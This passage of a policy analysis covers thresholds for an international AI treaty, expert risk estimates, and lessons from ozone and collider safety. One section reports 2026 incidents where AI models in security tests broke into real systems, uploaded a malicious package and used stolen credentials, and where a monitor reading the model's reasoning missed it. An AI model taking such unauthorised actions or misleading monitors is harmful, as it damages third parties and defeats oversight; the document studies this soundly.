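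Kaplan also objected that companies could make their perplexity look worse without weakening their models, and that a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could cheat and suggest that one could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly but lose little other capability. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

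Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If this also applied to the leading companies, which is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the pace. It would probably do less, because companies would shift their effort to training that the cap doesn't cover.

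Perplexity figures from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Suppose two models each give the word "unhappy" a probability of one in four. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so, as Davidmanheim points out, they would look closer to any fixed limit. A panel could fix this by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token, using the same secret text for every company's model.

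The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged the problems of comparing companies and of progress outside pretraining, and wanted perplexity used alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants to add measurements of what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what governments fear, but they are hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

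| Measure | When a developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms get more from the same compute |
| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | It ignores later training |
| Capability scores | After training, or at pauses during it | A dangerous model may already exist |

A panel should probably recommend all three limits, with the rules applying as soon as a model reaches any one of them. Companies could evade one limit, but evading all three at once would be much harder.

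Another option is to limit the compute a company spends on anything that makes models more capable, including reinforcement learning and experiments. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Somebody would have to rule on disputed projects, and if a panel did, it would be judging individual companies as well as giving advice.

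### One estimate of risk, several possible caps

Suppose the parties base the threshold on compute and ask a panel how likely a catastrophe would be over the next ten years if they let developers train models up to a given size. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cap on a training run | Panel's best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.01% | 0.002–0.08% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.07% | 0.01–0.6% |
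| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.5% | 0.06–4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3% | 0.4–20% |

A government that tolerates a 1% risk and relies on the best estimate would choose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. One that tolerates only a 0.1% risk would choose 10²⁴. Both accept all of the panel's findings, and more research into AI would not settle their disagreement.

The range of the panel's estimates matters as much as the tolerance. A more cautious government might want even the highest plausible figure to be below its tolerance, so it would choose 10²⁴ FLOP if it tolerated 1% and 10²³ if it tolerated 0.1%. Two governments could therefore agree on 10²⁴ for different reasons, which might make a treaty easier to negotiate. If the panel published only its best estimates, it would be making part of this choice for governments. A real panel would have no past AI catastrophes to count, so its ranges could easily be wider than these.

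Everyone would also have to agree on whether "risk" means the risk from each model or from all models together. If each of 20 models had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be about 2%. It would be lower if the models shared flaws, because they would then tend to fail together.

Ministers will be reluctant to announce that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is acceptable. They may prefer to ask the panel for "the safe level" and blame the experts if people object. The panel should refuse and give them the table, because any single level it named would depend on an unstated judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

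Experts can still help governments choose a tolerance by comparing AI with other dangers. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat the nuclear industry, where they require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Even a 0.1% chance looks too lenient by that standard. But a government can reply that AI might bring much larger benefits than a power station, and an expert on accident risk can't tell it how to weigh those benefits against the risk.

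### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI can do this, so the treaty limits compute instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
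| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is slightly lower than the compute used to train some of the best models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers guesses and do not estimate the risk at 10²⁴ or any other level, so a government willing to take slightly more risk couldn't tell from the draft how much a cap of 10²⁵ would add.

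The drafters also had to choose limits that inspectors could enforce. Under the draft, anyone can keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years 16 chips could do what previously took 144. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. A panel that advised on a lower cap would have to say whether anyone could still detect a breach.

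An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and decide by consensus. The only other organ would be the Coalition Technical Body, whose director-general the council would appoint for four years and could recall. The body would propose changes to the limits, keep a list of permitted training methods and monitor the larger training runs, and it could order a run paused.

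If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general can change a compute limit immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either country can restore the old limit by withholding its agreement. Each member also has a general veto over the body's decisions, but the draft leaves unclear whether a member could use it before the thirty days are over. The director-general can use the emergency power to raise a limit as well as lower it. It would be safer to allow only lowering.

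The draft treats exceptions much more leniently than emergency reductions. The body can authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, medical technology and other work that the director-general considers safe. These exceptions stand unless either country vetoes them in the council, whereas an emergency reduction lapses after a month unless both countries approve it. Inspectors' approval of individual runs would limit the damage, but a cautious treaty would require both countries to approve exceptions and would let emergency reductions stand unless one of them objected.

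The Technical Body would administer the rules it advises on. If it had approved a run that later looked dangerous, its staff would be embarrassed to report that the limit was too high. They might also be slow to conclude that the danger had passed, since lifting the limits would end many of their jobs. But they would see the code, data and unfinished models from every monitored run, and would probably notice better algorithms before anyone else. An outside panel without the same access would be less able to give useful advice.

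The parties could get most of both advantages by leaving the body in charge of inspections and emergency changes and giving a separate panel the right to see the body's evidence. When the director-general lowered a limit, the panel would publish its estimate of the risk at the old and new levels within three weeks, before the council had to vote. Three weeks is feasible if the evidence is good, since the cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results needed only two. Parties that are bound by the limit but have no vote on the council would at least see the reasons for it.

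Under the conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, crossing the compute threshold triggers only audits of the model and of its developer's security and management. A badly chosen threshold does less harm under this plan, because a harmless model just above it gets an unnecessary audit instead of a ban.

But the safety institutes can halt a model if they find its risk "unacceptable", and the plan leaves them to decide what that means. An institute whose government wanted a particular model might accept a 1% risk one month and reject a 0.5% risk the next. The parties could prevent this by writing a tolerance into the treaty and asking the institutes only to estimate the risk. The audits would also have to take place during training. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run it as well as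 how they train new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspections.

### When to raise a limit

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for lifting the limits in their draft. Researchers would need years of success in solving problems in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), and would need to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a single, internationally monitored project to develop the technology further.

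Researchers would have trouble building that record of success under a strict cap, because they could test their methods only on the weaker models it allowed. Raising the cap in small steps would help, since researchers could check at each step whether the methods still worked on a slightly stronger model.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes small steps of this kind. A relaxation condition is something that must happen before the parties raise the limit. Finke looked for precedents in nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none that specifies which achievements would end the treaty. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

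Finke grades the possible conditions on whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met, whether they leave governments enough freedom, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. Accuracy gets the most weight, followed by freedom. Five of the seven conditions are below.

| Condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
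|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties write the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades for incidents are too generous, because a low count may only reflect bad monitoring. Finke also notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

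A council of experts could judge whether safety research had improved enough. Finke considers asking it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. As written, the proposal would end the agreement if the risk were substantially lower with it in place. This must be a slip, because a lower risk would be a reason to keep the agreement. Governments might still reject the council's conclusion, because some care more about unemployment than about AI escaping control, or because they are more or less cautious than the council's members. These are disagreements about values, so the council should report its estimates and leave the decision to the parties.

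Alternatively, the council could judge solutions to a published list of problems, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems. Finke's candidates include proving that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, though many developers consider this unachievable. Others are explaining everything a model does in concepts that people can understand, and making a model resistant to people who try to trick it into giving dangerous help.

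An experiment on that third problem shows how easily a treaty that relied on private testing could raise its limit too early. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none of them made it fail on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The panel should therefore design the tests itself, keep some of them secret and repeat them with new attackers. Finke does not recommend any of these problems as a condition for raising the limit and thinks that none would be enough on its own.

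OpenAI's proposal also includes a condition for relaxing a limit. Many developers now check models by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki expects this to work less well as models improve. He suggests that developers might have to reach certain milestones before crossing the first limit, one of which could be a successor to that method. Kaplan also wants to track whether models can evade monitoring, so the two companies agree on at least one thing a panel should assess.

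Finke recommends that governments adopt limits now and write the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. These would have to cover AI outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances, such as a state outside the agreement starting to catch up.

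This approach is realistic about how little anyone knows, but it helps a government that wants the limits gone, which could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the limits instead stay until the council changes them, possibly for decades, so either the United States or China could keep them after the danger had passed. Keeping the limits too long would be a serious mistake, but governments can correct it later, whereas they might not be able to correct the mistake of ending them too soon.

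A fixed cap also becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after five years 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. In the invented table above, the risk at that level is more than 3%, although the parties had chosen a cap with a risk of 0.07%. Unless the agreement also restricted research, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the risk steady. The panel would need to publish a new table at least once a year, even when nobody had proposed a change.

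### How many experts make a consensus

The October 2025 statement, as Scher and colleagues quote it, sets no figure for "broad scientific consensus", but a simple majority would clearly be too low. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at everything. The majority put the chance below 10%, but most people would not consider even a 9% chance safe.

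The panel would have to ask each expert for a probability, and even then a large majority could be misleading. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts put the risk of the next step at 0.05% and the other ten put it at 10%. Nine out of ten agree that the risk is below 0.1%, but the average of all the estimates is just over 1%. Before relying on the ninety, a government should want to know whether the ten are badly informed or have seen something the others missed.

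The choice of experts matters just as much. Suppose that 95% of researchers at AI companies would raise the limit, compared with 60% of safety researchers elsewhere. A panel of 80 company researchers and 20 safety researchers would be 88% in favour, while an evenly divided panel would be about 78% in favour. If the treaty required 85%, the mix of members would decide the result. The company researchers know the newest models best but may profit from a higher limit. Many safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried. Requiring, say, three-quarters of each group would prevent either one from outvoting the other, much as the Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities of developing and other countries.

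The experts would also have to come from both the United States and China, since neither government is likely to raise a limit based only on the advice of the other's scientists. Finke proposes surveying experts in the two countries and expects their answers to conflict at present, with no clear majority. He thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent. That may well happen, but clearer risks would lead them to agree that AI is dangerous. They would still need evidence that the methods of control work before they could agree that it is safe.

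Lowering a limit should require fewer experts to agree than raising one, because the parties can reverse a mistaken reduction but can't take back a dangerous model once someone has copied it.

A small group of worried experts could delay new medicines and other benefits indefinitely by opposing higher limits. The treaty could reduce this problem by requiring anyone who objects to state in writing which test result would change their estimate. Researchers would then know what they had to show, and the parties could see whether the objectors kept changing their demands.

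## Judging a catastrophe that has no observational record

Asking experts which test result would change their estimate of the risk assumes that they have a sound way to estimate it. A critic could say they have none. Seismologists learned to recognise nuclear tests from about two thousand real ones. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records and can check their models against past decades. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there are no cases from which to estimate how often one would escape control.

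Nobody can check an expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe the way they can check a weather forecast. When a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain, we can count how often it rains on such days. An AI catastrophe will happen once or never, and until it happens, a panel couldn't tell whether to trust a member who puts the chance at 5% or one who says 0.01%. If the panel published a number anyway, governments might give up years of medical research because of a guess, and the panel would be using up the authority it had earned by measuring things properly. On this view, the panel should report what it has measured and say that it knows nothing about superintelligence.

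That would be honest, but the parties would still have to choose a cap, and even a lenient cap depends on a belief about the risk. The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem.

### A treaty signed on a theory

In 1973 two American scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, theorised that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades in a chain reaction. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs would carry chlorine there. None of them had observed any ozone loss. Later accounts differ on how much loss Rowland and Molina first predicted. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives 7–13%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20–30%.

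Official estimates then swung for a decade. Almost every year, modellers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California calculated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing the two main CFCs at the 1974 rate. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the 1985 international assessment, lists the results.

| Year of calculation | 1975 | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1984 | 1985 |
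|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of ozone | 14% | 7% | 19% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the US National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of ozone depletion from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% about three years later. It also mentions a British government report that called such estimates of doubtful significance. By 1984 the academy's estimate was 2–4%, and many people thought the problem had gone away. The assumed emissions were the same each time, but the estimates changed because chemists remeasured the speed of important reactions and found others they had overlooked.

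The modellers tried to measure their own uncertainty. In one study, they varied the reaction rates at random, within the limits of laboratory error, and ran the model 329 times. The average loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. In another, they discarded two of 100 pairs of runs because the losses were so extreme that they would have distorted the analysis. Those runs also implied unrealistic amounts of nitrogen compounds, which was a reason to drop them, but a panel that judges catastrophes should be reluctant to discard its worst results.

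Varying the known reactions could not reveal the effect of one missing from the model. Johnston and colleagues knew that several reactions that are very slow in a gas are fast on a surface, and they thought it quite conceivable that these took place on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. They could not say how much difference these reactions would make, so their figures left them out.

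In the same year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Benedick (2005) recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that they had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe, and that engineers had programmed satellite computers to reject readings that low. Donald Heath, who ran one of the satellite instruments, instead told the Los Angeles Times that his team had seen the low values and suspected the instrument. In both accounts, scientists distrusted correct data because it looked impossible.

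Rowland said at the time that none of the models in use showed the ozone hole. Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, explains that the reactions that cause it take place on ice in stratospheric clouds. The assessment had therefore named roughly the right kind of missing chemistry but published numbers that left it out. There was also no gradual warning, because chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. Ozone began to collapse only once chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion.

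Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says most scientists still considered it an anomaly. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. An expedition that found high levels of chlorine in the hole released its first results about two weeks after the signing. The July draft of the treaty, published by UNEP (1987), already described the controls as "precautionary measures".

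Governments can agree on binding limits before anyone has observed the disaster they fear, but those that limited CFCs had more evidence than an AI panel would. Chemists could measure CFCs in the air and reaction rates in the laboratory, whereas nobody has an equation that connects training compute to loss of control. Governments also did not commit to abandoning CFCs until scientists had confirmed ozone losses.

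The ozone record is most useful for showing how experts go wrong. The official estimate of ozone loss was at its lowest in 1984, a year before the hole became public, and the worst error came from something the models omitted. An AI panel should therefore publish its estimate alongside a list of what the estimate leaves out.

### What a clean record proves

Developers have released many models without a catastrophe, and statisticians can say exactly how reassuring that is. Suppose that each of n trials has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no disaster in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

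(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in each trial could still be as high as 0.3%. If it were any higher, that result would have been less than 5% likely. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million, a developer would need three million trials without a disaster.

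This bound is useful for one model that does the same kind of work repeatedly. Three million tasks without a serious incident would be good evidence that the next task won't cause one. But if users then gave the model a billion tasks, the bound would still allow a thousand incidents.

An upper bound calculated from a record without catastrophes does not carry over to a more capable model, because the calculation assumes that the probability of catastrophe stays the same. Thirty years without measurable ozone loss would give an upper bound of 10% a year, but only for years with little chlorine in the stratosphere. More such years would have lowered the bound, but it still would not have applied to chlorine levels above two parts per billion.

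The panel has to assume how fast risk grows with capability to estimate the risk from a stronger model. Suppose the bound for existing models is 0.3%. If the next generation is twice as dangerous, the bound becomes 0.6%, and if a hundred times, 30%. The clean record is equally consistent with both assumptions.

The record is weaker still for human extinction. People will never find a past extinction of humanity in the record, however large the risk was, because an extinction would have left nobody to look. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this point about physics experiments. The problem matters much less for smaller disasters, which leave survivors to record them.

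### When the safety argument itself is wrong

A developer without a relevant record could offer a theoretical argument that its model is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low risk figure from such an argument is hard to believe. The figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

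P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report.

Their test case was the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars still exist. An analysis based on this argument put the risk at less than two in a billion per year.

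Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The analysis did have a gap, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation was even more reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the laboratory had relied on a flawed argument until then.

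Physicists did better with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. They gave three arguments, each needed only if the earlier ones failed. First, any such black hole should evaporate at once. Second, one that did not evaporate would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and it should be unable to do so. Third, if black holes could survive and lose their charge, cosmic rays would already have made some that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers can still see these stars.

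Ord and colleagues still wanted more work before anyone switched the machine on. If society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, the risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered an argument for that. One of the physicists nevertheless spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small is useless as an estimate of the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger.

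The formula's most important input, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is itself a guess, as its inventors admit. The formula therefore cannot produce a trustworthy probability, but it can show which reassuring ones to distrust. It barely changes an estimate that is already high, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. But it lowers estimates that are close to certainty. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would be 10% if it were, the overall risk is about 91%.

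Suppose an AI developer puts the risk of catastrophe from a new model at one in a million. The panel thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then about one in 2,000. A second, independent argument with the same 5% chance of failing would reduce it to about one in 40,000. But if both arguments assume that the model cannot recognise when it is being tested, they could fail together, and the second would lower the risk very little.

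The 5% figure is invented, but a panel could replace it with a better estimate by recording how often developers had to withdraw or correct their safety arguments. It should expect a higher rate than in collider physics, because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years, and there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence.

### What experts say when someone asks them

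Surveys of experts do not depend on any single argument. In 2023 researchers asked 2,778 AI researchers several differently worded questions about extinction. One asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

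Well-known individuals disagree far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, with Bengio at 20%. The estimates differ partly because some people mean only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. Some of the figures come from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and people may have given them in passing, so they are a poor basis for a treaty.

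Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to almost the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and more than two years of rapid progress had passed, so the comparison does not show that either group was right.

Expert forecasts also change quickly. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, an even chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this change and warns that answers vary substantially with a question's wording and that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

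*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method, a Delphi study, with 272 experts from around the world. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider their own, which removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding or missing information. The experts still disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. They had no historical frequencies to calibrate their estimates of dangers such as misalignment and concentrated power. The study also found that disagreement about who is vulnerable was mostly factual, while disagreement about who should be responsible was mostly about values. A panel could sort its own disputes this way, because more research will help with only the factual ones.

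Experts' forecasts of nearer events can be scored. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. A common score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. An expert who said 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04, and one who said 30% scores 0.49.

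A panel would learn little from one question, but after 50 it would know which members tend to underestimate or overestimate AI. That partly answers the critic who says nobody can check these experts, but someone who is good at predicting what AI can do next year may still be bad at predicting whether people will keep control of it.

### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents in which models have misbehaved outside the laboratory are the closest thing to observations of the danger. The UN panel has interpreted the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic has published a longer analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

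In each test, the model was told to find text hidden on a fictional target, and that it had no access to the internet. A configuration mistake meant that it did have access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but because the company had the same name as the fictional target, the model assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

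In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the target was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had changed its view of the models' reasoning, concluding that they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

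This is good evidence that telling a model to stay inside a test does not reliably keep it there, and that developers can miss severe problems before release. Anthropic's audits had not predicted the behaviour. A type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated.

The four incidents are much weaker evidence of a model with a goal of escaping or taking control. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. All four models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes analysts who doubt that models are escaping on their own. A better test setup would have prevented these four cases, but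 not every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Nobody can turn the incidents into a probability either. The first three involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. But when researchers rebuilt the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. None of these figures is the rate in ordinary use, because the search included thousands of runs in which the model may never have had a reason to leave the test, and the simulation was designed to elicit harmful behavior. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts containing the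 fourth incident, so the number of known incidents depended on how thorough the search was.

A panel can still say how much an incident should change its estimate. Suppose it thought there was a 20% chance that current methods of control would fail on much stronger models, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the break-ins were three times as likely if the methods will fail than if they will work, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, because careless test setups would lead to break-ins either way, the estimate rises to 23%. Two experts who read the same transcripts could disagree about that multiplier, and the panel should publish both figures with the reasons for each.

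The multiplier is also easier to investigate than the final probability. Outsiders can replay the transcripts, as Anthropic did, and see whether small changes make the model stop. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, which matters because Anthropic has so far been judging its own models.

### Act now or wait for data

Evidence this weak leaves governments in what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes as an evidence dilemma. If they wait, proof may come too late, and if they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or aimed at the wrong danger. UN News (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres telling governments "do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report, but that was a politician's conclusion, which the panel's findings do not establish.

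In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Since wrongly dismissing an existential risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, the burden of proof falls on those who want to set it aside. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100 launches. Managers overruled the engineers who warned them about cold weather, and seven people died.

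Price responds to the complaint that nobody has objective probabilities for AI by saying that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people must use rough judgments whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. He takes more seriously the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That answer is only as good as the expert estimates it relies on, which are of the kind described above.

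His principle shows only that governments should investigate a serious risk and prepare for it, which may be less than some of its supporters want. Whether governments should ban large training runs depends on whether a ban would work and what its drawbacks would be. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature took the opposing view, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Price is right that Nature had no comparable body of expertise to support such a confident dismissal.

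Ozone science offers a better argument for waiting. The Livermore modellers also calculated how a large fleet of supersonic aircraft would affect ozone, predicting a 10% loss in 1974, a 4% gain in 1978 and a 7% loss in 1981. A government that acted on each new result would have banned the aircraft, allowed them and banned them again. Precaution about CFCs looks wise partly because the theory turned out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes many more cases in which regulators ignored warnings and people were harmed as a result. But a collection of ignored warnings cannot show how many other warnings were false. The agency describes the task as balancing the harm from too much restriction against the harm from too little.

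The choice depends largely on whether anyone can gather the missing evidence before the harm occurs. If a six-month experiment could show whether monitors catch a misleading model, governments would lose little by pausing until it finished. If the only way to learn whether a system can be controlled is to build it, waiting for data means accepting the risk. For each major uncertainty, a panel should therefore say what evidence would settle it, how long that evidence would take to collect and whether anyone could collect it safely.

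### Findings a panel could defend

A panel could defend a conditional finding, but not the statement that superintelligence has a 5% chance of destroying humanity. For example, it could find that monitors will miss some severe misbehaviour if developers train models well above today's level and monitoring gets no better. Experts can check each part of that finding, and governments that expect monitoring to improve can see exactly where they disagree with the panel.

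When the panel gives a range of probabilities, it should say whether the range comes from data, a model or people's judgment. It can also give a confidence level, as the IPCC does, though for superintelligence that level will usually be low. If the experts fall into two camps, one near 0.1% and one near 20%, the panel should report two ranges, because an average of about 10% would match neither camp's view.

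The panel should also name in advance the observations that would change its mind. The entries below are examples of what it might write after the incidents of 2026.

| Finding | What would increase concern | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into real systems only while pursuing an assigned task | A model hides evidence or pursues a goal nobody gave it | Outside investigators replay the cases and find simple misunderstandings |
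| Monitors can believe a model's mistaken reasoning | Monitors miss a serious case in ordinary use | Monitors catch nearly all the cases that outsiders plant, including misleading ones |
| Audits before release miss severe problems | Another incident of a kind that no audit covered | Developers' written predictions match what outsiders later find |

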